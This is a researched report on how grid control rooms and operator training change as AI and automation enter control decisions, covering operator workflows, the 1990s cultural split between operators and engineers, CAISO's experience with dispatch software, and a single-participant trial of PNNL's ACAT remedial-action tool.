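# How grid control rooms and operator training change when AI takes part in control decisions

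## What grid operators do, and which decisions algorithms already take

Operators run electricity grids from control rooms, day and night. In this report, "operator" means the person on shift and "grid company" means the organisation they work for, although industry documents often use "operator" for both. Some grid companies run transmission, the high-voltage network that carries bulk power over long distances. Others run distribution, the lower-voltage network that delivers power to customers, and a few mainly balance supply and demand across a region.

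Computers have long shared the work of controlling the grid, and some act without an operator's approval. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds software that learns from data and proposes actions that operators used to work out from experience. How operators receive this software depends a good deal on what their job already involves and which parts of it are already automated.

### A shift in the control room

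Operators mainly watch frequency, voltage and the flow of power on each line. Frequency (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe) falls when customers draw more power than generators supply, and rises when they draw less. Voltage differs from place to place and has to stay within limits that protect equipment. Too much power on a line overheats it.

The measurements arrive through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which lets operators see remote readings and switch equipment from a screen. A small or mid-sized transmission company receives thousands of readings every few seconds, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a US national laboratory's review of control-room practice. The review's example of a mid-sized control room has a shift supervisor, a lead operator and a second operator. If a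 switch can't be operated through SCADA, a field crew drives out and cranks it by hand. For most control actions, the operator still gives another person a spoken instruction, that person repeats it, and the operator confirms.

Operators spend much of their shift on contingencies, which are possible losses of a line, generator or other element that the grid must be able to survive. Contingency analysis software removes each element from a model of the grid in turn and recalculates the flows. For the western North American grid, that can mean more than 9,000 cases per run. North American rules require an assessment every 30 minutes. Most companies do one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if the calculation fails.

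Anderson and colleagues give an example from a training simulator. One of three parallel lines is out of service, and the other two each carry 70% of their limit. If one of those two fails, the last line has to carry both loads, or 140% of its limit, which an experienced operator can work out without a computer. The software calculates 134.8%, presumably because some of the power flows along other routes. Either way the line would trip, and others might follow. The operator therefore looks for a remedial action, a step that removes or prevents the overload.

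Operators usually start with steps that cost nothing, such as switching a line or a capacitor (a device that raises local voltage). Next, they change generators' output, which costs money because it moves the grid away from the cheapest arrangement. As a last resort, they shed load, deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. The operator tests the plan against the current state of the grid and against other contingencies, then submits it to a reliability coordinator, which has authority over a whole region. The time limit is usually 15 minutes for the most dangerous violations, those that could set off a cascade of failures.

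NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a voluntary guideline from the body that sets North American reliability standards, lists operators' tasks by role. Operators also monitor reserves, keep a plan for meeting the next 24 hours' demand, follow the weather, adjust planned outages when something else breaks, and talk to neighbouring operators. Situational awareness is an operator's grasp of what the grid is doing and what may happen next. It has three levels: perceiving the readings, understanding what they mean together, and projecting them forward. In the example of the three lines, seeing the 70% is perception and anticipating the 140% is projection.

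*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written from inside the French transmission company RTE, puts more emphasis on manual work. Operators had forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours and good simulation tools, but little software that suggested what to do. They worked out solutions by hand, mostly from experience, and checked them in the simulator. Learning a different part of the grid could take months. Marot and colleagues argued that operators could not keep supervising everything on dozens of screens as wind, solar and cross-border trade made the grid more variable.

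### Who decides at each timescale

The simplest way to sort grid decisions is by the time available. The table shows the usual arrangement; details differ between companies.

| Time available | What has to happen | Who or what decides today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions of a second | Disconnect a faulty element; in the last resort, disconnect blocks of customers | Relays and pre-programmed schemes, with no operator involved |
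| Seconds | Correct small gaps between supply and demand | Speed controls at power stations, then automatic generation control |
| Minutes | Share output among generators at least cost; deal with an overload or a voltage problem | Optimisation software shares out the output while operators supervise; operators choose remedial actions |
| Hours | Start a power station; postpone maintenance | Operators, with forecasts, simulations and help from engineers |
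| The day ahead | Choose which generators will run; settle planned outages | Optimisation software and planning staff; the reliability coordinator can refuse an outage |

Switching a line is quick, as Marot and colleagues point out, but starting a power station can take hours. An operator who expects trouble at six in the evening may therefore have to act at two in the afternoon, on a forecast that could turn out wrong. Operators have the most room for judgement in these early decisions, and most proposals for AI assistance are for decisions of this kind.

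Nobody calls the top two rows AI, and they are much older than the current wave of it. A protective relay measures current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a set limit. No person could do this in time. Automatic generation control works a little more slowly. Every few seconds a central computer calculates how far its area is from balance, in a sum that looks roughly like this:

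error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here β converts a frequency deviation into megawatts. Suppose an area should export 500 megawatts but exports 480, while frequency stands at 59.98 hertz instead of 60. With β at 1,000 megawatts per hertz, the error is −20 − 20, or −40 megawatts, and the computer signals generators to produce 40 megawatts more. The operator sees the result but does not approve each signal. Course notes from Iowa State University describe this method as many years old and still used in its basic form. Cohn's *Transitions From Analog to Digital Computing in Electric Power Systems* recounts that electric utilities were using analog computers for calculations and controls before the Second World War, and that many were then slow to replace them with digital ones.

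Anderson and colleagues nonetheless describe the control room as having only "a small amount of automation". That is fair if one counts kinds of decision, but a count of commands would show automatic systems sending far more than operators do. Operators have worked alongside automatic control for their whole careers, so their objections to AI are hard to read as objections to automation in general.

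### Rules, optimisation and learned models

The age of the older systems is only part of why operators accept them. The kind of algorithm matters as well.

The most familiar algorithms follow fixed rules. Relays work this way, and so do remedial action schemes, which might disconnect a particular generator whenever a particular line fails. Engineers can write the rule down and test it before anyone depends on it. Operators often follow written rules too, and a machine that follows such a rule does something an operator could have done. The control room manual of ERCOT (2023), the grid company for most of Texas, consists largely of actions to take when given conditions are met. For example, when fast reserves fall below 3,200 megawatts and will not recover within 30 minutes without further deployment, and the slower reserve is already in use, the company asks large customers who have volunteered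 for such cuts to reduce their consumption. The manual names the desks that must then post notices and make hotline calls.

Mathematical optimisation searches for the best answer under stated limits. It is commonly used to find the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets demand and keeps every line within its rating. If a line is too full to carry more cheap power, the software calls on a more expensive generator on the other side. Nobody can check such an answer at a glance, but the goal and the limits are explicit, and engineers can trace why one generator ran and another did not. The usual weakness is the input data. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that most pricing anomalies in the company's real-time market came from incorrect input data, and that some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

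Learned models get their behaviour from examples or trial and error rather than from rules that people write. ERCOT made modest use of them in August 2025. Forecasting tools predicted how much charge batteries would hold and how much power large flexible customers would draw, from two hours to a week ahead, mainly by averaging the results of several models. ERCOT was also developing a learned tool to catch those pricing anomalies. It attributed the slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what such models do, which makes experts hesitate where reliability is at stake. Other reasons were scattered and incomplete data, staff hired for their knowledge of power systems rather than machine learning, and security standards that restrict cloud computing.

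Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s, yet Anderson and colleagues judged in 2024 that few if any had reached a control room. They attribute this to changes in the grid's layout as lines go in and out of service. The current layout may not be in a model's training data. This technical problem would remain even if every operator wanted to use AI.

Language models, the learned models behind chatbots, can read procedures, call other software and explain results in ordinary sentences. ERCOT saw a future role for them in advising operators during emergencies, including on load shedding. In the same document, ERCOT wrote that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications, and listed thin training data on power systems, poor adaptation to physical principles and cybersecurity risks. An operator or another program would therefore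 have to check the advice, and there may be little time for that in an emergency. Some of these limits will have eased since August 2025 as models improved, but the scarcity of grid data and the security risks are harder to fix from outside the industry.

### Advice, approval and closed-loop control

How much an algorithm may do is a separate matter from what kind it is. Three arrangements cover the cases.

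A decision-support tool gives advice. It proposes or ranks actions, and the operator chooses one and carries it out. Contingency analysis is a modest version, since it identifies the problem but does not propose a remedy. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, from the California grid company CAISO, describes a prototype "co-pilot" that the company has been testing. It looks for anomalies in requests to take equipment out of service, which staff otherwise check by hand.

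With action after approval, the software prepares a complete action, such as a switching sequence, and carries it out once the operator approves. The operator still decides, but doesn't prepare the plan. In closed-loop control, the algorithm carries out its decision without waiting for approval. Relays and automatic generation control work this way. Since 2025, Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, has also used a closed-loop system to activate balancing energy, which is power that a grid company calls up or down at short notice to keep supply equal to demand.

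Other industries use finer scales of automation. Marot and colleagues borrow one from public transport, whose five grades run from manual driving to trains with no staff on board. They place their proposed assistant nearest the middle grade, semi-automatic operation, but object that such scales make full autonomy the goal. They want software that leaves operators responsible and makes them better at their job.

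They worried about over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. It can happen under any of the three arrangements, including plain advice. An operator is out of the loop after losing track of the system because a machine has been running it, and this becomes more likely as the machine does more. The machine also takes the routine cases and leaves people the hard ones, which demand more skill than before, while people lose the practice that built that skill. Human-factors researchers call this an irony of automation. Marot and colleagues recommended regular training and manual problem-solving as a remedy. An approval step is no guarantee against over-reliance, because if operators approve everything, the arrangement comes close to closed-loop control with a delay.

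### Culture, and the position in late 2026

For control rooms, the term "organisational culture" is most useful in a narrow sense, meaning the shared habits of judgement about what counts as safe, what counts as proof and who may decide.

Anderson and colleagues describe how these habits differ between operators and engineers in the United States. Operators there generally come from line crews, substations or naval reactors, while engineers often hold advanced degrees. An engineer may treat two transformers with the same rating as identical, but an operator knows each by its sound, its temperature and the resistance of its crank handle. Engineers tend to welcome new tools, while operators put consistency and availability first. This contrast is simplified and does not hold everywhere. Marot and colleagues report that the operators at RTE are themselves highly trained engineers.

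*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a questionnaire answered by 15 Nordic operators. The group saw automation as essential for a more volatile grid, but raised concerns about reliability, stress and the skills the work would demand. Past experience with too many tools and outdated systems added to their hesitation. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the responses show that operators can want automation and still doubt a particular tool.

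Grid companies' public positions are similarly cautious. PJM, which runs the transmission system and power market for all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, held a conference on AI in October 2026. Afterwards, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that the company was not talking about autonomous operation and that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". Khan saw a major role for AI in better tools, including those for outage planning, forecasting, checking whether generators follow instructions, and operator training. The example already in use is an office tool, built with Google's Tapestry project, that reviews applications from new power plants that want to connect. Khan's article is a policy statement on PJM's own news site and is not binding. It concerns the decisions that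 still need judgement rather than all closed-loop control, since automatic generation control is standard for any company that balances a grid.

The US government is funding tools for those decisions. Its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, aims to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects in fields from fusion to enzyme design, so the grid is only one part of the programme. An Arizona State University team will build an AI that assesses stresses such as extreme weather and offers solutions to operators, and it plans to develop the tool with them, according to KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026). Argonne National Laboratory's assistant, GridMind, works with different language models, reasons across separate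 analysis tools and recommends actions. Its developers report consistently correct results in their own tests and say it "doesn't replace operators". The largest of these grid awards with a published sum is $14.2 million over three years, to a group led by Brookhaven Lab. That project is mainly for planning and aims to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. Its partners include several utilities and New York's grid company.

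All three leave the decision with people. The programme's goals for the grid are more ambitious in tone. The Department of Energy's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* calls for making decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving electricity cost and reliability by at least 10%. It also gives the utilities' "low risk tolerance" as one reason for federal involvement. Many operators would regard that low tolerance as part of the job, and even if a tool produces an answer a hundred times faster, they still have to believe it before they act on it.

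## Automation in six utilities in the 1990s: why operators and engineers disagreed

Operators' trust was already a practical problem in the 1990s, when many electric utilities were automating their distribution networks. The projects often saved less than engineers had forecast. Utilities delayed some, cut back others and gave up on a few. The equipment was often not the cause of these problems.

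One explanation comes from *Occupational Cultures as a Challenge to Technological Innovation* (von Meier, 2002), first published in 1999 in *IEEE Transactions on Engineering Management*. Alexandra von Meier held 56 interviews with 71 people at six utilities, three in California and one each in New York, New Jersey and Germany. Most interviewees were operators or engineers who dealt with distribution, and a few were "troublemen", who work in the field. She let them raise their own topics and analysed their answers qualitatively. Earlier in the research, she had also watched people at work in power plants, most of them nuclear.

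She studies the cultures of occupations rather than of whole companies. She labels people "operators" or "engineers" more by how they think than by their job title, so someone with an engineering degree can count as an operator.

### Two pictures of the same grid

Engineers, in this account, have an abstract, analytic, formal and deterministic picture of the grid, and nobody could design a grid without simplifying it in this way. In this picture, a transformer is a rating and a few other figures. Definite rules connect the parts, and the behaviour of the whole follows from that of the parts, so anyone who knew the rules and the starting conditions well enough could work out what would happen next. Engineers treat random events as a separate problem and apply probability to it.

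Operators' picture of the grid is physical, holistic, empirical and fuzzy. When they see a symbol on the screen, they think of a particular switch, which makes a certain noise and shakes its pole when it closes. At one utility the engineering department drew a wall map of the operators' territory, but the operators found it useless because it reminded them of the piping diagram of a nuclear plant. Operators assume that an action in one place may have effects in another, even if nobody can name the mechanism. They expect equipment to do what it did last time, even when analysis predicts otherwise, while engineers expect it to follow the rules even if it didn't last time. Operators also take some uncertainty for granted everywhere, and one called his system a "live, undulating organism".

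This way of thinking suits people who have to act immediately on incomplete data. It lets them combine readings, gaps and doubtful reports into one overall impression, the situational awareness that operators depend on. Officers on US Navy aircraft carriers call this awareness "having the bubble".

Anderson and colleagues restate the contrast for today's control rooms and connect it with research on how firefighters decide. An experienced firefighter recognises a type of situation, thinks of one likely action and runs through it mentally, moving on to another only if the first seems inadequate. Operators work in much the same way, but also test the action in a computer simulation. Optimisation software compares many options at once and picks the one with the best score. Anderson and colleagues conclude that operators will probably not use a tool if its logic or presentation of results does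 not support their own sequence of thought.

### What each group looks for in new equipment

Operators and engineers both want a grid that is safe, reliable and efficient, but they disagree about which of these still needs work. Many engineers think their profession solved safety and reliability in theory long ago, so they find efficiency more interesting. Operators see efficiency as a number that somebody calculates afterwards, whereas safety is an immediate concern. In every shift that von Meier interviewed, at least one person had witnessed a death or severe injury or had been partly responsible for one. The mistake operators dread most is sending power into equipment that somebody is still touching.

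From these starting points, the two groups arrive at different tests for a new device.

| Engineers prefer | Their reason | Operators prefer | Their reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | A faster system wastes less time and energy | Stability | Slow changes leave time to notice a problem and correct it |
| Precision | Only a precise reading can be highly accurate | Veracity | A rough figure that is right is safer than an exact one that may be wrong |
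| Information | Surplus data cost almost nothing to ignore | Transparency | Sorting through data takes attention when there is none to spare |
| Control | Anything adjustable can be improved | Robustness | A grid that settles by itself needs fewer interventions, and any intervention can go wrong |

The last row is the least obvious. An engineer can ignore a control that nobody needs, but an operator who gains a control may also be expected to use it and may face managers who ask why it is idle. Several operators gave her versions of the motto "When in doubt, don't touch anything."

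The operators' four qualities are found mostly in older equipment. Utilities used to achieve stability and robustness largely by installing more and bigger components than they needed. Operators benefit from this approach but do not have to pay for it. Because it is expensive, engineers had good reason to look for something cheaper.

### What SCADA changed

The most common form of distribution automation was SCADA, which let operators work a switch themselves instead of directing a field crew by telephone or radio. Customers got their power back sooner and crews spent less time driving. Engineers also saw a chance to rearrange circuits more often to spread the load and reduce losses. US utilities had been installing SCADA for about two decades by then, though most distribution systems still lacked it.

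Many operators liked SCADA and readily listed its advantages, but every installation in the study met some resistance. The wait for the crew had been useful. "Now you don't have time to think," one operator complained. Another, who had recently thought he had opened a switch when he hadn't, explained that "my fingers were faster than my mind". The person in the field had also double-checked each step and could report early signs of damage that no sensor measured. Operators who worked silently at their terminals also knew less about what their colleagues in the control room were doing.

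Operators worried most about whether they could trust the screen. If it shows a switch as open when the switch is closed, a field worker may die. Some operators therefore sent someone to check the switch's position or operate it by hand. Staff at one utility remembered a colleague who, three years after SCADA arrived, still sent someone to the substation to operate a switch.

The new data also led higher offices to make new demands on control rooms. One supervisor recalled that in the first year, people at a higher office kept calling to say that the control room must relieve one switch or another. In the second year, the supervisor told the operators to ignore them. Operators often did not fully use SCADA's capabilities, so utilities saved less than they had planned.

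### Objections to computers that decide

The operators objected much more strongly to expert systems, which are programs that apply rules meant to capture what a human expert knows. Some only recommended actions, while others carried them out in closed-loop control. Expert systems were still experimental in power distribution, so most of the objections were predictions.

Operators thought such a program could not foresee enough. One said "the computer has no idea" when a fallen line jumps around without drawing enough current to trip a circuit breaker. Another pointed to the 1991 East Bay firestorm in the hills around Oakland, and to the risk of testing a circuit when there is "a van with six kids under it".

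Operators also doubted the data. A crew that runs out of the specified wire may install a thinner piece that cannot carry the same load, while the database still lists the specified wire. An operator with 25 years of experience estimated that "a database is never more than 85% accurate". The percentage is a guess, but ERCOT's pricing errors decades later showed that the problem is real.

Another objection was that a program would always follow the rules. One operator described a colleague who had broken them by switching in two transformer banks because he knew it would work, and who supposedly saved thousands of customers from losing power. Stories like this are weak evidence, because those in which breaking a rule caused a blackout are less likely to be retold.

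Lastly, operators expected to lose their skill. A retired supervisor thought that someone who had worked with the system all year would probably know what to do in an emergency, but that with everything automated "you're standing there with your face hanging down". New operators would be affected most, since they would never build a mental map of the network. Aviation researchers already knew this problem from automated cockpits. Some engineers argued instead that the grid was becoming so complex that operators might be unable to restore power after a large failure without an expert system.

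At the US utilities that were automating, these reservations led to delays, smaller projects and some cancellations. Operators could disregard a recommendation, override the automatic mode or keep working by hand. A leading engineer at one utility said the company had more or less abandoned an ambitious demonstration programme because of "attitude problems" in the operations department, though the operators there might have explained it differently.

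### How anyone knows that a switch is safe

Von Meier thought "attitude" was the wrong word for the difference between operators and engineers. Her main example is a remotely controlled switch that might close but report that it is open. An engineer points to the specifications and the performance record. An operator who has never used this type of switch asks what will happen to the crew if the report is wrong. Von Meier argues that they would disagree even if both knew the exact probability of that failure, because they disagree about how one knows that the switch is safe. Analysis convinces the engineer, but the operator wants to see the switch work for a period under the conditions in which the crew will rely on it.

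She therefore doubted that education would end the conflict. Some engineers believed that operators objected mainly because they did not know what modern equipment could do. She agreed that teaching helps, but operators do not accept test results alone, however many they are shown.

She calls both positions contextually rational, meaning that each follows logically from assumptions that make sense in the person's own job. Engineers could never finish a design if they treated every component as unique, while operators would sooner or later put someone in danger if they trusted every component to meet its specification.

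The argument gives good reason to doubt that a better presentation will win operators over. It is weaker as a claim that facts cannot settle the matter, because using the equipment also produces facts. Many of the operators she interviewed had come to like SCADA, presumably by working with it. An engineer could also put the operator's doubt in engineering terms: the tests may not have included switches that have stood outdoors for twenty winters, so the published failure rate may not apply to this one. The disagreement is then about how well test results apply in the field, and a trial on old switches could reduce it.

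No utility can try an expert system in ten firestorms before relying on it, because such events are so rare. The operators' standard of proof is reasonable for a switch they use every week, but almost no new system could meet it for rare emergencies, even one that would handle them better than the operators do.

### Weaknesses of the study, and the question of jobs

Von Meier chose the six utilities mainly because she could get access to them, although she thought the American ones covered a fair range of experience with automation. She found most of her interviewees through other interviewees, which can bring in people who think alike. Everyone she presented the two categories to recognised them at once, but people also recognise stereotypes. She does not compare the German utility with the American ones, and she bases her claim that the contrast holds across countries on earlier research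 on nuclear plants. She describes her method as a way to develop hypotheses, not to test them. Anderson and colleagues still relied on the study 25 years later and found few other sources on how operators use their tools.

She set out to explain both positions, not to measure who was right, and she did not compare accidents or outages before and after automation. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, did collect data on switching errors in 1998 and 1999 from 159 operating units at 133 utilities. Its *Switching Practices Survey* (2000) found a few working practices that clearly separated the units with low error rates from those with high ones. EPRI's *Approaches to Error Avoidance* (2005) reported that error rates differed about tenfold between utilities. With a spread that wide, a simple comparison of utilities with and without SCADA would prove little. As late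 as 2019, Adams and Murchison wrote in *Human Reliability Analysis in the Electric Grid Domain* that they knew of no earlier attempt to apply to the grid the methods the nuclear industry uses to estimate the probability of human error.

A rival explanation is that operators were protecting their jobs and their standing. Quite a few senior people in the industry thought the conflict would end only when a generation of operators retired. Concern for jobs certainly played a part in some disputes over automation. In *Three Cultures of Management*, Schein also distinguishes operators from engineers, whom he describes as preoccupied with "designing humans out of the systems", and adds executives as a third group. He describes a company whose engineers wanted automatic machine tools. Middle managers would forward the proposal only if it showed labour savings, so the team more or less invented the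 figures. The union then demanded a guarantee that nobody would lose a job. Once installed, the machines proved far more costly and less effective than promised.

Von Meier replies that self-interest does not fully explain the operators' objections. The objections follow from what their work has taught them, and operators and engineers shared a personal commitment to the grid that utilities had long encouraged. This shows that operators could have objected in good faith, but not that they did. People can make a sound argument for selfish reasons, and interviews are a poor way to tell whether they are doing so.

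Operators' complaints about SCADA are hard to put down to fear for their own jobs. SCADA mainly threatened the work of field crews and gave control-room operators more direct power over the network, yet the operators still complained about losing checks and time to think. With expert systems, nobody can separate operators' fear for their jobs from their concern about losing their understanding of the grid, because a computer that makes the decisions threatens both. In either case, a warning that a wire will overheat because the database is wrong about it can be correct whatever the operator's motive.

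### California's grid control room

Emery Roe and Paul Schulman reached similar conclusions in a different setting. Their book *High Reliability Management* draws on years of research into California's electricity grid, much of it in CAISO's transmission control room, where by 2004 software was already making decisions that operators used to make. Their work is not entirely independent of the earlier study, since von Meier thanks a Berkeley research project on high-reliability organisations and cites Schulman's early work in that field.

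High-reliability organisations run systems whose failure the public will not tolerate, so they have little room to learn by trial and error. In *Transitioning to Autonomy*, a talk for a NASA workshop, Schulman (2015) distinguishes two ways of running these systems. The classic method keeps everything steady, including the system's inputs and how people respond. CAISO could not do this because conditions on its grid kept changing, so its operators used experience and improvisation to constantly vary what they did and keep the result steady.

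The operators' record in the electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 was better than its reputation. De Bruijne and van Eeten, in *Systems that Should Have Failed*, count rolling blackouts on eight days, for 27 hours in total. Customers lost no more electricity than an hour's supply for all the homes in the state, which was within the normal range for the utilities that had run the grid before. Other measures, such as the number of overloaded lines, showed that the grid was running closer to failure. De Bruijne and van Eeten credit the operators' experience and informal deals, and want training to cover when not to follow a procedure. De Bruijne (2006), in *Networked reliability*, likewise found that reliability had come to depend more on what control rooms did in real time. No similar control room went through the same crisis with inexperienced staff, so how much the operators contributed is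 a matter of judgement.

Two later changes gave software part of that work. In October 2004 CAISO introduced a program that searched every five minutes for the cheapest way to balance supply and demand, and that was meant to reduce the need for dispatchers' judgement. Schulman reports that the early errors were easy to see, such as a dispatch of 5 million megawatts, about a hundred times what California uses on its hottest days. Later errors were harder to detect. Operators could no longer follow the logic of some instructions, and staff at many power stations complained that their orders had become erratic. In response, operators deliberately biased the demand forecast they fed into the program to get more sensible answers. The software engineers then used these workarounds to tune the program.

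This confirms many of the distribution operators' fears about expert systems, but it also shows that resistance can do some good. The workarounds were the best available record of the program's errors, and a manager who had banned them as disobedience would have lost that record.

The second change, which was larger, automated a day-ahead market with prices at 3,000 points on the grid. CAISO introduced it all at once, so operators could not undo only the part that was causing trouble. They told Schulman that a change of a single megawatt, too small for them to detect, could now make a huge difference. The software also used the available power so fully that "we have nothing left to help out without cutting into our reserves". Project managers had promised that control room staff would rise to the occasion. One operator agreed that they had, but said the new system demanded too much attention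 for too long. CAISO's *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability* describes a support team since set up to coordinate tool maintenance so that operators on shift can concentrate on the grid.

Schulman concludes that automation tends to improve reliability when there are few variables to control, conditions are steady, and the action must be fast and gives quick feedback. It becomes risky when there are many variables, conditions keep changing, and predicting the outcome takes experience. A protective relay fits the first description, and restoring a network after a storm fits the second. This distinction is more useful than a general verdict on automation, although it comes from a small number of cases.

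Roe returned to the subject in 2021 in *A National Academy of Reliable Infrastructure Management*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. One engineer he interviewed called control-room operators "Neanderthals", but Roe himself had never met an operator who opposed an innovation that widened their options, made the work less volatile or gave them more room to manoeuvre. He proposed these criteria as a test for new technology.

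Roe's observation seems to contradict von Meier, whose operators were wary of extra control. This is probably because operators welcome an option they are free to ignore but resent one that head office expects them to use, as in the first year of SCADA. Roe's observation does not settle the argument about self-interest either, because more options also give operators more discretion, which most people like having at work.

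### Which predictions about SCADA came true

Later records allow a rough check on what the operators of the 1990s said.

The operators' distrust of the screen has held up best. Drawing on a survey of 24 utilities, EPRI advises that, to avoid errors, the person responsible for a crew should inspect the isolation points on site before accepting that the equipment is safe to work on. It also quotes a US federal safety rule requiring utilities to disable and tag the remote control of a switch that could restore power to the crew's equipment, unless the design makes disabling it impossible. Idaho National Laboratory describes a test of a new circuit breaker in which the dispatcher compares the screen with the breaker's actual position, operates it remotely and compares again, while a line worker also operates it by hand. So the industry's own procedures call for the kind of physical proof that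 operators wanted, but only at particular moments, and do not support sending a person to every switch.

The complaint about lost thinking time has some support. EPRI recommends that utilities encourage operators not to rush, and let them stop or slow the work when they are tired or overloaded. But it doesn't blame SCADA for the rushing, and it recommends the same for field crews.

Operators were also right that the computer would sometimes fail. NERC's *Loss of Substation Data Circuits to SCADA* (2018) describes a company that lost part of its remote monitoring and control for more than 30 minutes while moving operations from its backup control centre to the main one. NERC's *Control Network Communication Path* (2015) describes a loss of SCADA communication during a change that staff had already made to an identical server without trouble. Staff restored communication by switching back to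 the other data centre. Neither incident left operators as helpless as the retired supervisor had predicted, but both happened during routine work.

The problem of too much data has probably grown. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from a US national laboratory, mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds, too fast for any operator to read and judge them. Engineers now propose using AI to reduce this burden, which earlier automation helped to create.

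The human contact that operators feared losing has largely survived. In 2019 Adams and Murchison still described distribution operators restoring power through either SCADA or a field crew, and transmission operators still rely on spoken instructions. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory researchers who studied transcripts from the 2003 blackout found that operators telephoned their neighbours for information that was usually available on a display. The operators were looking for a second source, which the field crew used to provide, though an engineer might call the phone calls inefficient.

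SCADA became ordinary equipment, and operators who once doubted it now have colleagues who have never worked without it. It is still unknown whether SCADA made switching safer or more dangerous overall, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of accidents before and after its introduction.

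## Two American laboratory assistants for operators: ACAT and eGridGPT

Most of the operators von Meier interviewed in the 1990s had to guess what taking advice from a computer would be like. Two US national laboratories have since built prototypes of decision-support tools. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) made ACAT, which recommends remedial actions, and published a trial of it in 2022. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) described eGridGPT, an assistant based on language models, in 2024. The AI in both is now old, but they still give useful evidence of what people with control-room experience want from an assistant, because many of the complaints about ACAT would apply equally to a much better model.

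### How ACAT arrives at a recommendation

The AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT) was meant to suggest the remedy, which contingency analysis leaves to the operator. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers simulated many states of one grid, with different levels of demand and generation, and ran contingency analysis on each. They then trained a neural network on the results.

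ACAT takes in the current pattern of demand and generation, along with the violation to fix. An algorithm compares this pattern with known stable states and works out a series of steps from the unsafe state to a safe one. The neural network checks whether those steps would cause new violations. ACAT then displays the steps as text on a large monitor, including where to act and what to do there, such as shedding load or shifting generation.

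The same paper describes how an operator would solve such a problem without help. In its example, the loss of one line would cut the voltage to 0.80 of its normal value, low enough for the manual to permit load shedding. The operator has 15 minutes. There are no capacitors near the weak spot, so the operator asks for the nearest generator, which is off but available, to start. The voltage would still be too low with that generator running, and there is no other nearby, so the operator disconnects customers as a last resort.

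### One engineer, seven scenarios

PNNL tested ACAT with one participant over three part-days in its replica control room. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control-room operation. One of the two papers reports seven scenarios and the other six, but the design and trust results match so closely that both almost certainly describe the same trial.

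After a training session, he worked through the scenarios on a standard test grid, with and without ACAT, and never saw the same scenario twice in a day. He could always consult a paper operations manual, and he could test a solution on one console before carrying it out on another, which represented the live grid.

The researchers measured three things:

- **Workload.** A harness recorded his heartbeat, because the intervals between beats vary less when mental effort is high. He also filled in a standard questionnaire after each run.
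- **Trust.** He rated either ACAT or the manual from 1 to 5 on reliability, competence, how well he understood it, his faith in it and his attachment to it.
- **Performance.** The researchers recorded the time he took, how much he changed the grid, and any violations he left behind.

The table gives times in seconds and scores for changes to the simulated live grid, where lower is better. For runs without ACAT, it shows his first attempt.

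| Scenario | Difficulty | Time without ACAT | Time with ACAT | Changes without ACAT | Changes with ACAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High voltage in the north | Easy | 591 | 0 (solved from memory) | 2 | 1 |
| High voltage in the west | Easy | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Overloaded lines into the west | Easy | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Lost transformer in the south | Medium | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
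| Risk of voltage collapse on long lines | Medium | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Voltage collapse in the west | Medium | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Possible blackout | Hard | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect on time overall. ACAT probably contributed little to two of the three faster runs. He solved one from memory, and the other has the same change score as a repeat run without ACAT, which suggests that he reused his own solution. In the third, the voltage collapse in the west, he was confident that a single action would be enough and skipped a step of the plan he had just tested, which left a violation unresolved.

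In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the manual on every measure. His average ratings in those scenarios ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 for ACAT and from 3.00 to 3.33 for the manual. After his first run, however, he had rated ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the manual, so he seems to have lost trust in it by using it. He rated the manual much higher even in the hardest scenario, where the contingency analysis software failed to find a solution and he had only the manual and ACAT to help him.

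The evidence on workload is mixed. The participant's heartbeat suggested that he made more effort with ACAT in three scenarios and less in one, the lost transformer. But in his questionnaire for that scenario, he reported more effort with ACAT. He generally reported little strain with or without it.

His comments are more informative than the scores. He said that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified places by "bus" number (a bus is a node in the computer model), but operators know substations by name. It recommended load shedding too often, whereas he resolved every scenario without it. It also recommended more generation too rarely and never proposed switching a line or starting an idle power station.

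Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT objectively helped with the lost transformer and the overloaded lines, because the participant changed the grid less when he had it. That reading is generous, since he had already solved the transformer problem once without ACAT. According to the shorter paper, he also tended to disregard the recommendations, so in some of the runs with ACAT he may have solved the problem himself without using its advice.

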